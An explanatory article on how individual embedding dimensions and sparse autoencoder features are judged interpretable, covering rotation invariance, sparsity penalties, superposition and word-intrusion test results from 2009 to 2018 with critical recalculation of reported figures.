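# How individual embedding dimensions are judged interpretable, from word-intrusion tests to sparse autoencoder features

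## What a single dimension is, and why it need not mean anything

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar lists. A list usually has between a few dozen and a few hundred numbers. A dimension is one position in the list, together with the values that all words have there. A language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, also computes lists of numbers for every input it processes. Researchers call these numbers activations, and they call each position in the model's original lists a neuron.

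Since the early 2010s, researchers have asked whether a single dimension corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as animals or legal language. The basic method is to rank the vocabulary by its values on one dimension and check whether the top words belong together. One group of researchers has done this with word embeddings since 2012, and another with the activations of language models since 2023. Both face the difficulty that a dimension of an ordinary embedding has no particular reason to mean anything.

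### Rotating an embedding

Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods of the 2010s, learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Training adjusts both sets until the dot products between word and context vectors fit the statistics of the text. (A dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results.) *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the objective depends on the vectors only through these dot products, both in these two methods and in the older latent semantic analysis. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by that matrix's inverse leaves the dot products unchanged, so the new embedding fits the text exactly as well as the old one. With 300 dimensions, that matrix has 90,000 entries that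 the text does not determine.

Many of these transformations stretch or skew the space, which changes how similar two words look. Rotations do not. A rotation matrix R (mirror images included) satisfies RRᵀ = I, so for any two vectors x and y, written as rows,

(xR)·(yR) = xRRᵀyᵀ = xyᵀ = x·y.

Lengths and angles survive, and so do the cosines that people use to measure the similarity of words. The labels on the axes do not. Take four words in two dimensions and turn them all by 45 degrees:

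| Word | Before | After | Sum of absolute values, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1.41 |
| dog | (0.9, 0) | (0.64, 0.64) | 0.9 and 1.27 |
| Paris | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1.41 |
| London | (0, 0.9) | (−0.64, 0.64) | 0.9 and 1.27 |

Rotating the vectors leaves the dot product of cat and dog at 0.9 and that of cat and Paris at 0. Before the rotation, the animals score high on dimension 1 and the cities on dimension 2. Afterwards, cat and Paris tie for the highest value on dimension 2, with dog and London just behind, and nobody could name what that dimension is about.

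Training the same model twice shows how arbitrary its dimensions are. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with fastText, a relative of word2vec, and compared the fifty highest and fifty lowest words of each dimension. He then rotated both models onto their principal axes, the directions along which the word vectors vary most, and found that their leading dimensions shared far more words than the raw dimensions had. He also showed that two runs with nearly the same cosines between word vectors differ, under mild conditions, by something close to a pure rotation. A meaning found for dimension 57 in one run may therefore not apply to dimension 57 after retraining.

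Zobnin proposes a score for a dimension that is high when similar words have similar values on it, and proves that the total over all dimensions is the same under every rotation. A rotation can therefore raise one dimension's score only by lowering others. For the four words in the table, each dimension gets the same score in the tidy orientation as in the mixed one, because unrelated words have a dot product of zero and mixing them doesn't lower the score. A score based on dot products can thus miss differences that are obvious to someone reading the word lists.

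### What a sparsity penalty changes

As the last column of the table suggests, adding a penalty on the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) to the training objective makes the orientations unequal. The vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, while the same vector turned by 45 degrees has a penalty of about 1.41. A penalty on squares would not distinguish them, since 1² = 1 and 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1. The L1 penalty favours vectors that lie along an axis and are therefore sparse, with most of their values at zero. Forbidding negative values also restricts rotation. In the example, any rotation gives some word a negative value, unless it only swaps the two axes.

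*Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling*, a 2022 paper on statistical models with hidden variables, claims only that sparsity "can partially solve" the indeterminacy. The orientation with the lowest sparsity penalty need not be the right one. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) constructs a table in which three blocks of rows each load on a single dimension and a fourth block loads on all three. Once the fourth block has more rows than each of the others, minimising the L1 norm leads away from the true sparse orientation. The penalty therefore provides a basis for choosing the axes, which a dense embedding lacks, but that basis is only the count and size of the numbers. Someone still has to check whether the resulting dimensions make sense to a person.

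### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

The rotation argument mostly fails for neurons. Many layers of a network apply an activation function to each coordinate separately. The most common textbook example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU leaves (0, 1) unchanged but turns the rotated version, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71), which is shorter, so rotating it back does not recover (0, 1). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis, because the architecture makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with them. They write that "it doesn't make sense to analyze basis directions" in word embeddings. They say the same of the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer of a transformer (the standard language-model design) adds its output.

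In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Even if the training objective favors no particular set of coordinates, as the rotation argument holds, the training procedure may still favor one.

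A privileged basis does not guarantee that neurons are interpretable either. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (here, properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm if each feature is rare, because two features are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the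 two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on its neighbours. No rotation can align five directions with two axes. If real networks are like this, giving each feature its own dimension would take more dimensions than the network has.

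Polysemantic neurons do not prove the hypothesis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that a network with no more features than neurons would also have them if the features were not aligned with the axes. They can appear even when activity is sparse. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to more than one feature. To explain why, they consider a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, never present together, that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. This advantage depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train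 language models, and need not hold under squared error, the loss used in the methods described next.

### The objective that both lines share

Both lines of research look for a longer, sparser list behind the one they start from. Write x for the given vector, D for a dictionary whose rows are directions, and z for the new list, with one entry for each row of D. The task is to choose D and all the z so as to minimise, summed over the inputs,

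‖x − zD‖² + λ Σ|z|, with z ≥ 0.

The first term is the squared error of rebuilding x as a weighted sum of dictionary rows. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. If the dictionary has a single row of length 1, and x is a times that row, the best z is a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.2, an a of 1 gives a z of 0.9, and an a of 0.05 gives zero. The penalty is meant to remove small values, but it also shrinks large ones. Many recent systems avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts.

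Doubling the length of every row of D and halving z leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of every row. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, instead add a small penalty on the size of D. They turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into overcomplete ones, meaning vectors with more dimensions than the originals. Each new vector had 3,000 numbers, 91 per cent of them zero. The condition z ≥ 0 is optional in their work. When it is imposed, a dimension can be absent or present but cannot be negative, so only the high end of its ranking can be interpreted.

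There are two ways to get z. Sparse coding solves for it, input by input, with D held fixed, then improves D with the z held fixed, and repeats. An autoencoder trains a second set of weights, the encoder, to compute z in one step. SPINE, a method from the late 2010s, did this for word vectors. The standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) for model activations is

z = ReLU((x − b)E + c)

x̂ = zD + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|

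where E holds the encoder's weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. ReLU takes care of z ≥ 0. Each entry of z is one SAE feature, and the matching row of D is its direction. Cunningham and colleagues simplify further and use Dᵀ as the encoder, on the view that the direction which detects a feature should also be the one that writes it back.

The one-step encoder is fast but less accurate. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse code, even under conditions where an exact solver could. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs all lie in a space with no more dimensions than x has, and applying a ReLU to each coordinate cannot map that space onto the larger one containing the true codes. Bricken and colleagues knowingly chose the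 weaker method because it could handle their 8 billion training examples, and because they worried that a stronger solver might find features that the network itself cannot access.

### What counts as interpretable

In most of this literature, a dimension is interpretable if a person can tell what its high-valued items have in common. Faruqui and colleagues expect the top words to form semantic or syntactic groups. They compare a dense dimension, whose top words are "see, n't, recommended, depending, part", with a sparse one, whose top words are "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief". The word-intrusion test quantifies this kind of interpretability by having a judge find the one word that doesn't belong among a dimension's top words.

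The definition covers only the top of the ranking. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask that all of an interpretable feature's values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Cunningham and colleagues show a residual-stream coordinate that would fail this second standard, because it responds most to apostrophes but represents different things at different levels of activation. A judge who saw only its strongest examples might well call it interpretable.

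Neither standard requires that the model use the dimension for anything. Bricken and colleagues distinguish the inputs that activate a feature from the changes in later layers when someone alters its value. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so its objective does not measure those later effects. For a word embedding, the question of later effects hardly comes up until someone builds a system that uses it.

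In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely an SAE's interpretability tracks its usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each on how well written descriptions of its features predicted where the features were active, and on how well amplifying a feature steered the model's output towards the matching concept. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30. Ties aside, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they kept only the features whose amplification most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to roughly zero. Steering is only one test of usefulness, and a demanding one, but the result is reason enough not to treat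 a high interpretability score as evidence that the model relies on the feature.

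## 2009 to 2012: the word-intrusion test reaches word embeddings

### A test built for topic models

The word-intrusion test began with topic models, which are used to find themes in a collection of documents. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. In one model of New York Times articles, for example, a topic gives high probability to "film", "theater", "director" and "stage". Researchers read lists of a topic's most probable words to check their models, and search tools displayed these lists to users. But researchers mostly compared models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents left out of its training. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) objected that held-out likelihood doesn't measure whether the topics make sense, and devised a test that uses human judgment.

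Each item combines the five most probable words of a randomly chosen topic with an intruder, a word that has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The low probability makes the intruder unlikely to fit the theme, and the high probability elsewhere keeps judges from singling it out merely because it is rare. A judge sees the six words in random order and clicks on the one that does not belong. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Nothing connects the words in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", so people typically guess, and a guess finds the intruder one time in six.

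If S judges see an item whose intruder is ω, and judge s picks the word iₛ, the topic's score is

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the two words match and 0 if they do not. Chang and colleagues call this share of correct judges "model precision". Later papers often shorten it to precision, though intrusion accuracy is a plainer name. A companion task, topic intrusion, shows the title and opening of a document with four topics, three that the model assigned to it and one that it did not, and asks which topic is out of place.

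Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 New York Times articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, making 18 models in all. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates each document's mixture of topics separately, without assuming that some mixtures are more likely than others. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) makes that assumption and treats the topics as nearly independent of one another. The correlated topic model (CTM) also learns which topics tend to occur together. According to their conference slides, Chang and colleagues showed 50 topics from each model to eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, for a total of 7,200 judgements on the word-intrusion task. A job of ten items paid between 7 and 15 cents. The researchers had removed proper nouns, because early trials required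 too much encyclopaedic knowledge, and they told workers to go by the meanings of the words, not grammar or spelling.

The judges' ranking of the models differed from the ranking by prediction. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, CTM had the best held-out log-likelihood per word, at −7.387, against −7.427 for LDA and −7.436 for pLSI. Across the six combinations of corpus and number of topics, CTM had the best likelihood in three. It did best in five on a second measure, the average rank that a model gives to the words a document actually contains. Yet judges did worst on CTM's topics, and in most cases they did best on LDA's. Within each kind of model, intrusion accuracy also tended to fall as likelihood rose. Each of those trend lines is based on only three models per corpus, which is weak evidence for a general trade-off but enough to show that a better likelihood does not guarantee more meaningful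 topics.

A low score can have several causes. Chang and colleagues suggest that CTM suffers because its topics are correlated, so an intruder drawn from one topic may fit quite well into another. Judges could then miss the intruder even if the five top words were coherent. A stray word within the topic can also lower the score. One LDA topic from the New York Times had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis", so at most one found the real intruder, and the topic scored badly even though it is clearly about lawmaking. Words with several meanings also lowered accuracy somewhat, as it had a weak negative correlation (−0.235) with the number of senses that WordNet, a lexical database, lists for the displayed words.

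### The argument from feature norms

Three years later, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied the test to word embeddings in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. Their first example is the word "pear" in an embedding made by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a large table into a few hundred columns. The vector as a whole works well, since its nearest neighbours are "mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry, melon". But the dimension on which "pear" has its largest weight is hard to interpret. Its highest words are "action, records, government, record, search", and its lowest are "sound, need, s, species, award".

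Murphy and colleagues draw on psychology to argue for a different kind of embedding. In feature-norming studies, researchers ask people to list the properties of a concept and pool the answers. A concrete concept usually gets about 10 to 20 properties, and concepts from different domains share few of them. Limbs matter for animals and wheels for vehicles, and storing negative facts, such as that dogs have no wheels, would be wasteful. They conclude that a cognitively plausible set of features should record only positive facts, cover every domain of the vocabulary, and use only a few features for each word. An embedding that meets these requirements is non-negative and sparse. A raw table of word counts also meets them, but it treats synonyms as unrelated columns, so it still needs some compression.

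The argument supports the form of the vectors better than their content. Feature norms describe concrete concepts, whereas the vocabulary in this study includes adverbs and function words. The method's dimensions are also not properties in the psychologists' sense. The strongest ones for "motorbike" correspond to cycling, leisure vehicles, vehicle sales, accidents and litigation, and racing. Murphy and colleagues contrast these with Strudel, an earlier system that extracts properties directly and lists "sidecar" and "helmet" for the same word. They acknowledge that their method cannot model the feature-norming task they started from.

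### From word counts to sparse vectors

Murphy and colleagues counted two kinds of co-occurrence in ClueWeb, a large collection of English web pages. One table recorded grammatical relations in 16 billion words of text, for instance that "coach" appears as the object of "fires". The other recorded which of 10 million documents each word appears in. They converted the counts to positive pointwise mutual information,

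PPMI(w, f) = max(0, log [p(w, f) / (p(w) p(f))]),

where w is a word, f is a grammatical relation or a document, and p is a share of all the observations. Suppose that a word makes up 1 in 1,000 observations and a feature 1 in 100. By chance they would occur together once in 100,000. If they occur together ten times as often as that, the value is ln 10, or about 2.3. If they occur together less often than chance predicts, the formula returns zero. The measure thus favours distinctive combinations over merely frequent ones. Because it also exaggerates the importance of very rare ones, the researchers first discarded low counts.

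Next they compressed each table to 1,000 columns by SVD and joined the results, which gave 35,560 words with 2,000 numbers each. Their method, Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE), starts from these vectors because using the full tables would have taken far more computation. NNSE minimises the sparse-coding objective set out earlier, with z ≥ 0 and a penalty weight λ of 0.05, and limits each dictionary row to a length of at most 1. The dictionary may contain negative numbers, which it needs because the SVD vectors have negative entries and the weights cannot be negative. The largest NNSE model had 1,000 dimensions, half as many as its input, so none of the models in the experiments was overcomplete.

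For comparison, they took the first 50, 300 or 1,000 dimensions of an ordinary SVD of the same data. SVD orders its axes by how much of the variation in the data each one accounts for. This normally fixes their directions, whereas the directions of word2vec's axes depend on chance. The comparison therefore tests whether axes with fixed directions are also meaningful.

### Three judges and one intruder

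For each dimension, Murphy and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by value and took the top five words. The intruder had to come from the bottom half of that ranking and also be in the top tenth of some other dimension. One item from the 1,000-dimension NNSE model reads:

bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each item for one cent per answer. The score is the percentage of dimensions for which a majority of the workers picked the intruder. The researchers tested every dimension of the smaller models and a random 300 from the models with 1,000 dimensions.

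The requirement that an intruder rank in the top tenth on another dimension excludes fewer words than it seems to. If a word's ranks on different dimensions were independent, its chance of missing the top tenth on all 49 others in a 50-dimension model would be 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 per cent, and practically zero in the larger models. Real ranks are not independent, and a rare word may score low everywhere, but many intruders are probably close to random picks from the bottom half. Workers can easily spot such intruders for the wrong reason. They could reject "quickly" because it is the only adverb, without noticing that the five nouns are parts of a house. Chang and colleagues had told their workers to disregard grammar, but Murphy and colleagues mention no such instruction.

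The bottom half also differs between methods. On a typical NNSE dimension, more than 80 per cent of the words have the value zero, so the intruder is a word to which the dimension does not apply. On an SVD dimension, the bottom half can include words with large negative values. The test does not measure whether those words belong together, although they may give the dimension its meaning.

The table below combines the intrusion test results with the paper's sparsity figures. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages and the number of dimensions tested, and the last column from the number of active (non-zero) dimensions per word.

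| Dimensions | NNSE accuracy | SVD accuracy | Active NNSE dimensions per word | Zeros in NNSE, as reported | Zeros in NNSE, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% (36 of 50) | 44% (22 of 50) | 9.0 | 81.94% | 82.0% |
| 300 | 92.33% (277 of 300) | 46.33% (139 of 300) | 28.8 | 90.39% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 85.67% (257 of 300) | 27.67% (83 of 300) | 51.1 | 99.95% | 94.9% |

NNSE scores higher at every size, by 28 points at 50 dimensions, 46 at 300 and 58 at 1,000. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, and the word lists show the same contrast. Murphy and colleagues drew five dimensions at random from the 1,000-dimension NNSE model. One has the top words "delhi, india, bombay, chennai, madras" and another has "pundits, forecasters, proponents, commentators, observers". A random draw from the 300-dimension SVD model produced "well, long, if, year, watch" and "plan, engine,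 e, rock, very".

Murphy and colleagues note that both methods peak at 300 dimensions. The NNSE peak is probably real. They suggest that a model with only 50 dimensions has to put several concepts into each one, which would make its intruders harder to find, but they give no reason for the decline from 92 to 86 per cent at 1,000. The SVD scores at 50 and 300 dimensions differ by about two points, well within the error of a 50-item test, so only the drop at 1,000 needs explaining. SVD adds new dimensions without changing the earlier ones, so the 300- and 1,000-dimension models have the same first 300. If those kept their 46 per cent accuracy, the other 700 must average about 20 per cent, barely better than a single judge's guess. The later dimensions account for the least variation, and on this estimate most of them are meaningless to a human reader.

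The 99.95 per cent sparsity reported for the 1,000-dimension vectors must be a mistake. It would leave each word with half an active dimension on average, but the same table gives 51.1. The paper's other count, 1,818.2 words per dimension out of 35,560, also implies about 94.9 per cent zeros. The figures for 50 and 300 dimensions are consistent. The correction affects the comparison with people, because a word at 1,000 dimensions has roughly three to five times as many active dimensions as the 10 to 20 properties in the norms. It does not affect the comparison with SVD, whose vectors have no zeros.

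### What the sparse vectors cost

A method could produce tidy word lists by throwing away information, so Murphy and colleagues checked whether NNSE vectors were still useful. They used two noun categorization tests, two sets of human similarity ratings for word pairs, and 80 synonym questions from an English-language exam. SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions and declined beyond that on some tests. NNSE did far worse than SVD with few dimensions, but it kept improving as dimensions were added and reached a similar peak.

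Murphy and colleagues also tried to predict brain activity. Nine people thought about the properties of 60 concrete nouns while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For each person, a regression was trained on 58 of the nouns to predict the scans from the word vectors, then tested on matching the other two nouns to their scans. The best results of the two methods were nearly identical. On this test, SVD's performance did not decline in large models. They attribute this to the regression, which can give useless dimensions little weight.

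On these measures, NNSE gained interpretability without losing performance, provided it had enough dimensions. Intrusion accuracy was highest at 300 dimensions, but Murphy and colleagues write that NNSE needs at least 1,000 to perform well. Choosing the larger model would lower intrusion accuracy by about seven points.

The experiment does not show whether sparsity, non-negativity or both made NNSE more interpretable than SVD, because Murphy and colleagues tested no embedding with only one of these properties. They also did not test SVD after a rotation chosen to make its dimensions easier to interpret. They remark that NNSE is about as interpretable as the LDA topics of 2009, but the scores are not directly comparable because Chang and colleagues averaged over individual judges, while Murphy and colleagues counted whether a majority found the intruder. If each judge finds the intruder 80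 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three finds it about 90 per cent of the time.

### Adding brain recordings and phrases

Two extensions of NNSE followed, and Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell were co-authors of both. Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, added recordings of brain activity. They reasoned that text and brain data are noisy in different ways and could correct each other. For 60 nouns, the sparse vector z had to rebuild the word's text statistics x and also one person's brain recording y, each through its own dictionary:

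‖x − zD‖² + ‖y − zB‖² + λ Σ|z|, with z ≥ 0.

The other words, about 17,000 nouns in all, had only the text term. The recordings can still change their embeddings, because words with and without recordings share the same dimensions.

Fyshe and colleagues collected people's answers to 218 questions, such as "Is it alive?", about the 60 nouns. Distances between the joint vectors matched distances between the answers more closely than those between text-only vectors did. The joint vectors also made it easier to use another person's brain activity to tell which noun that person was viewing. The second dictionary links each dimension to a pattern in the brain. A dimension with the top words "bathroom, balcony, kitchen" mapped onto the fusiform area, which earlier research had associated with words for shelter.

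The paper reports no intrusion test of these vectors. Fyshe and colleagues cite the tests of 2009 and 2012 to support the claim that the vectors are interpretable, but those scores may not carry over. The 2012 penalty weight of 0.05 left four of the 60 nouns with only zeros in the text-only model, so the researchers halved it. In the joint model with 1,000 dimensions, each dimension had more than about 25 per cent non-zero entries, compared with an average of 5 per cent in the NNSE model of the same size. A few convincing word lists and brain maps cannot show how many of the 1,000 dimensions a judge would find coherent.

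The second extension, compositional NNSE (CNNSE), did include a word-intrusion test. In *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015) designed it so that the vector of a phrase such as "military aid" could be predicted from the vectors of its words. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the phrase's vector and the average of the two word vectors. They then wrote 100 intruder questions for each of three models, following the 2012 procedure but with five judges per question.

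| Model | Questions on which a majority agreed | Reported intrusion accuracy | Majority picked the intruder, out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 74 | 17.6% | 13 |
| NNSE | 94 | 86.2% | 81 |
| CNNSE | 90 | 88.9% | 80 |

The last column is reconstructed from the reported percentages. These equal 13 out of 74, 81 out of 94 and 80 out of 90, so Fyshe and colleagues appear to have left out the questions on which no majority agreed. When all 100 questions are counted, CNNSE goes from slightly ahead of NNSE to one correct answer behind. Fyshe and colleagues treat the two as equally interpretable, and both ways of counting support that. The NNSE score is also close to the 85.67 per cent from 2012 for a model of the same size, though it comes from different text statistics and a vocabulary that included phrases.

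The judges who saw the SVD dimensions were evidently not guessing, although Fyshe and colleagues describe SVD's score of 17.6 per cent as close to chance, which is one in six. Five people guessing at random among six words would produce a majority on only about 21 per cent of questions, and these judges produced one on 74 per cent. On 61 questions they agreed on a word that was not the intruder, just as the judges in 2009 had agreed on "taxis". One of the top words must have stood out for some other reason, perhaps its grammar or its rarity. People can therefore answer these questions consistently even when the dimension means nothing to them.

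The intruder test also could not detect what the new penalty had improved. For each of 200 phrases, Fyshe and colleagues took the strongest dimension in NNSE and in CNNSE, showed workers the top words of both, and asked which list was closer to the phrase. Among the phrases on which a majority of workers agreed, they preferred CNNSE's list for 54.5 per cent and NNSE's for 29.5 per cent. For the rest, the majority rated the lists equal or rejected both. The two models' dimensions were about equally coherent, but CNNSE assigned phrases to more fitting ones. Chang and colleagues had made the same distinction by testing topics separately from their assignment to documents.

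Readable dimensions also helped explain the remaining errors. Human raters considered "large number" and "great majority" very similar, but the phrases shared none of their ten strongest CNNSE dimensions. The word list for the top dimension of "great majority" began with "candidacy, candidate, caucus", so Fyshe and colleagues could see that the model had captured the political sense of "majority".

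## 2015 to 2018: sparse codes computed from existing word vectors

By 2015, researchers could download word2vec and GloVe vectors trained on billions of words. These dense vectors worked well in practice, but their individual dimensions were hard to interpret. In 2012, NNSE had learned sparse vectors from word counts. Several groups now computed sparse codes from the pretrained dense vectors instead.

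Converting finished word vectors into sparse codes requires only the vectors, not the text they were trained on. The resulting code can contain only information that was already in the vectors. If one dimension of a sparse code computed from GloVe groups medical words, the dense GloVe vectors already held that grouping, spread over many dimensions.

### Sparse overcomplete word vectors

Faruqui and colleagues' method, which later papers call SPOWV (sparse overcomplete word vectors), minimises the sparse-coding objective set out earlier plus a term τ‖D‖². They set τ to 0.00001 so that the rows of D stay close to length 1.

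Faruqui and colleagues applied the method to four public embeddings. GloVe and skip-gram, a form of word2vec, have 300 numbers per word. The Global Context vectors have 50 and come from a neural network that also took the surrounding document into account. The multilingual vectors have 48 and were built from text in several languages. For each embedding, they tried dictionaries 10 and 20 times as long as the input, with three values of λ. Among the settings that made at least 90 per cent of the values zero, they kept the one that did best on WS-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. They did not test whether the dimensions made sense to people when choosing the settings. The chosen dictionaries had 3,000 rows for GloVe and skip-gram, 500 for Global Context and 960 for the multilingual vectors.

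The reported sparsity is an average, and individual words may differ widely from it. At 98 per cent zeros, the average Global Context word has about 10 active dimensions out of 500, yet Faruqui and colleagues report that three animal words have 102 active dimensions in common. Either common words are far less sparse than rare ones, or one of the figures is wrong.

The word-intrusion test used the 25 dimensions of each embedding whose values had the highest variance across words. With four embeddings, this made 100 questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Each question showed the four words with the highest values in a dimension, plus an intruder that met the 2012 conditions. In one question, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder was "identity". Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

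Three judges answered every question. They found 61, 53 and 56 per cent of the intruders in the dense dimensions and 71, 70 and 72 per cent in the sparse ones, so average accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, allowing for judges' tendency to succeed on the same questions, so the 14-point gain is unlikely to be luck. Faruqui and colleagues pooled the four embeddings, so the gain could be large for one and absent for another. They tested the version of their method that permits negative values, but the questions covered only the high end of each dimension.

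According to the paper's table, accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent and agreement between the judges rose from 70 to 77 per cent, although the text describes the first rise as one in agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, went from 0.40 to 0.45. Two judges who missed the intruder by choosing different words probably counted as agreeing. A kappa of 0.40 at 70 per cent agreement implies that chance alone would produce agreement half the time, which is far too high for people choosing among five shuffled words. But two judges who are each right 57 per cent of the time would by chance be right together or wrong together on 0.57² + 0.43², or about 51 per cent, of the questions. The figures for the sparse vectors fit the same reading.

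### SPINE: an autoencoder with two sparsity penalties

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2018) replaced sparse coding with an autoencoder trained on the 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors of 15,000 common words. Each of the autoencoder's 1,000 hidden units becomes one dimension of the new embedding.

Training begins by adding random noise to a word vector x. The rest works like the standard sparse autoencoder, except that a function called cap takes the place of ReLU in the encoder:

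z = cap((x + noise)E + c)

The function replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The network's error is the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the clean vector x, so the network has to learn to ignore the noise, which makes it a denoising autoencoder. Subramanian and colleagues found that the noise made the codes 6 per cent sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

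Two penalties, both with a weight of 1, make the code sparse. Write mⱼ for the average value of dimension j over the vocabulary. The average sparsity loss is

ASL = Σⱼ max(0, mⱼ − 0.15)²,

which costs nothing as long as each dimension's average stays at or below 0.15. On its own it would not ensure sparsity, because a dimension could have the value 0.15 for every word. The partial sparsity loss rules this out. It is the average over all words of

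PSL = Σⱼ zⱼ(1 − zⱼ).

Each term is zero when zⱼ is 0 or 1 and largest when zⱼ is 0.5. A dimension that equals 0.15 for every word adds about 0.13 per word to the loss, while one that equals 1 for 15 per cent of the words and 0 for the rest has the same average but adds nothing. At comparable reconstruction error, including this loss increased sparsity by 22 per cent on GloVe and 67 per cent on word2vec.

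The L1 penalty in SPOWV shrinks large values as well as small ones, whereas PSL moves any value above 0.5 towards 1. The L1 penalty also doesn't depend on how activity is spread across dimensions. Suppose there are two dimensions, and each word has a value of 1 on one of them and 0 on the other. The L1 penalty is the same whether each dimension is active for half the vocabulary or one is active for all of it. ASL penalises the second arrangement more, because a dimension that is active for every word doesn't help tell words apart.

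SPINE's codes are not especially sparse. Their values are close to 0 or 1, so an average value of 0.15 allows 150 active dimensions per word and 2,250 words per dimension. *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023) reports 85 per cent zeros for SPINE and 90 per cent for SPOWV. Subramanian and colleagues repeat the argument for sparsity from feature norms, but 150 active dimensions is many times the 10 to 20 properties that people list for a concept. If SPINE's dimensions are easier to interpret than SPOWV's, a higher share of zeros cannot be the reason.

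Subramanian and colleagues also chose their settings differently, using 2,000 held-out words and an automatic coherence measure by Lau and colleagues, which estimates how well a dimension's top words belong together. The settings that scored highest on coherence reconstructed the input badly and did poorly in applications, so the team limited the reconstruction error and picked the most coherent setting within that limit.

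### The 2018 intrusion test

Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original vectors and with a SPOWV baseline that they trained themselves. They tested 300 dimensions from each of the six sets of vectors, which covered every dimension of the dense embeddings and a random sample of the sparse ones. Each question followed the 2015 format of four top words and one intruder. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of the answers at random.

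| Vectors | Intrusion accuracy | At least two workers agreed | All three agreed | At least two agreed on a wrong word (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% | 76% | 22% | 53% |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 28.18% | 74% | 21% | 46% |
| SPINE from GloVe | 68.35% | 83% | 47% | 15% |
| word2vec | 26.08% | 77% | 18% | 51% |
| SPOWV from word2vec | 41.75% | 79% | 28% | 37% |
| SPINE from word2vec | 74.83% | 91% | 48% | 16% |

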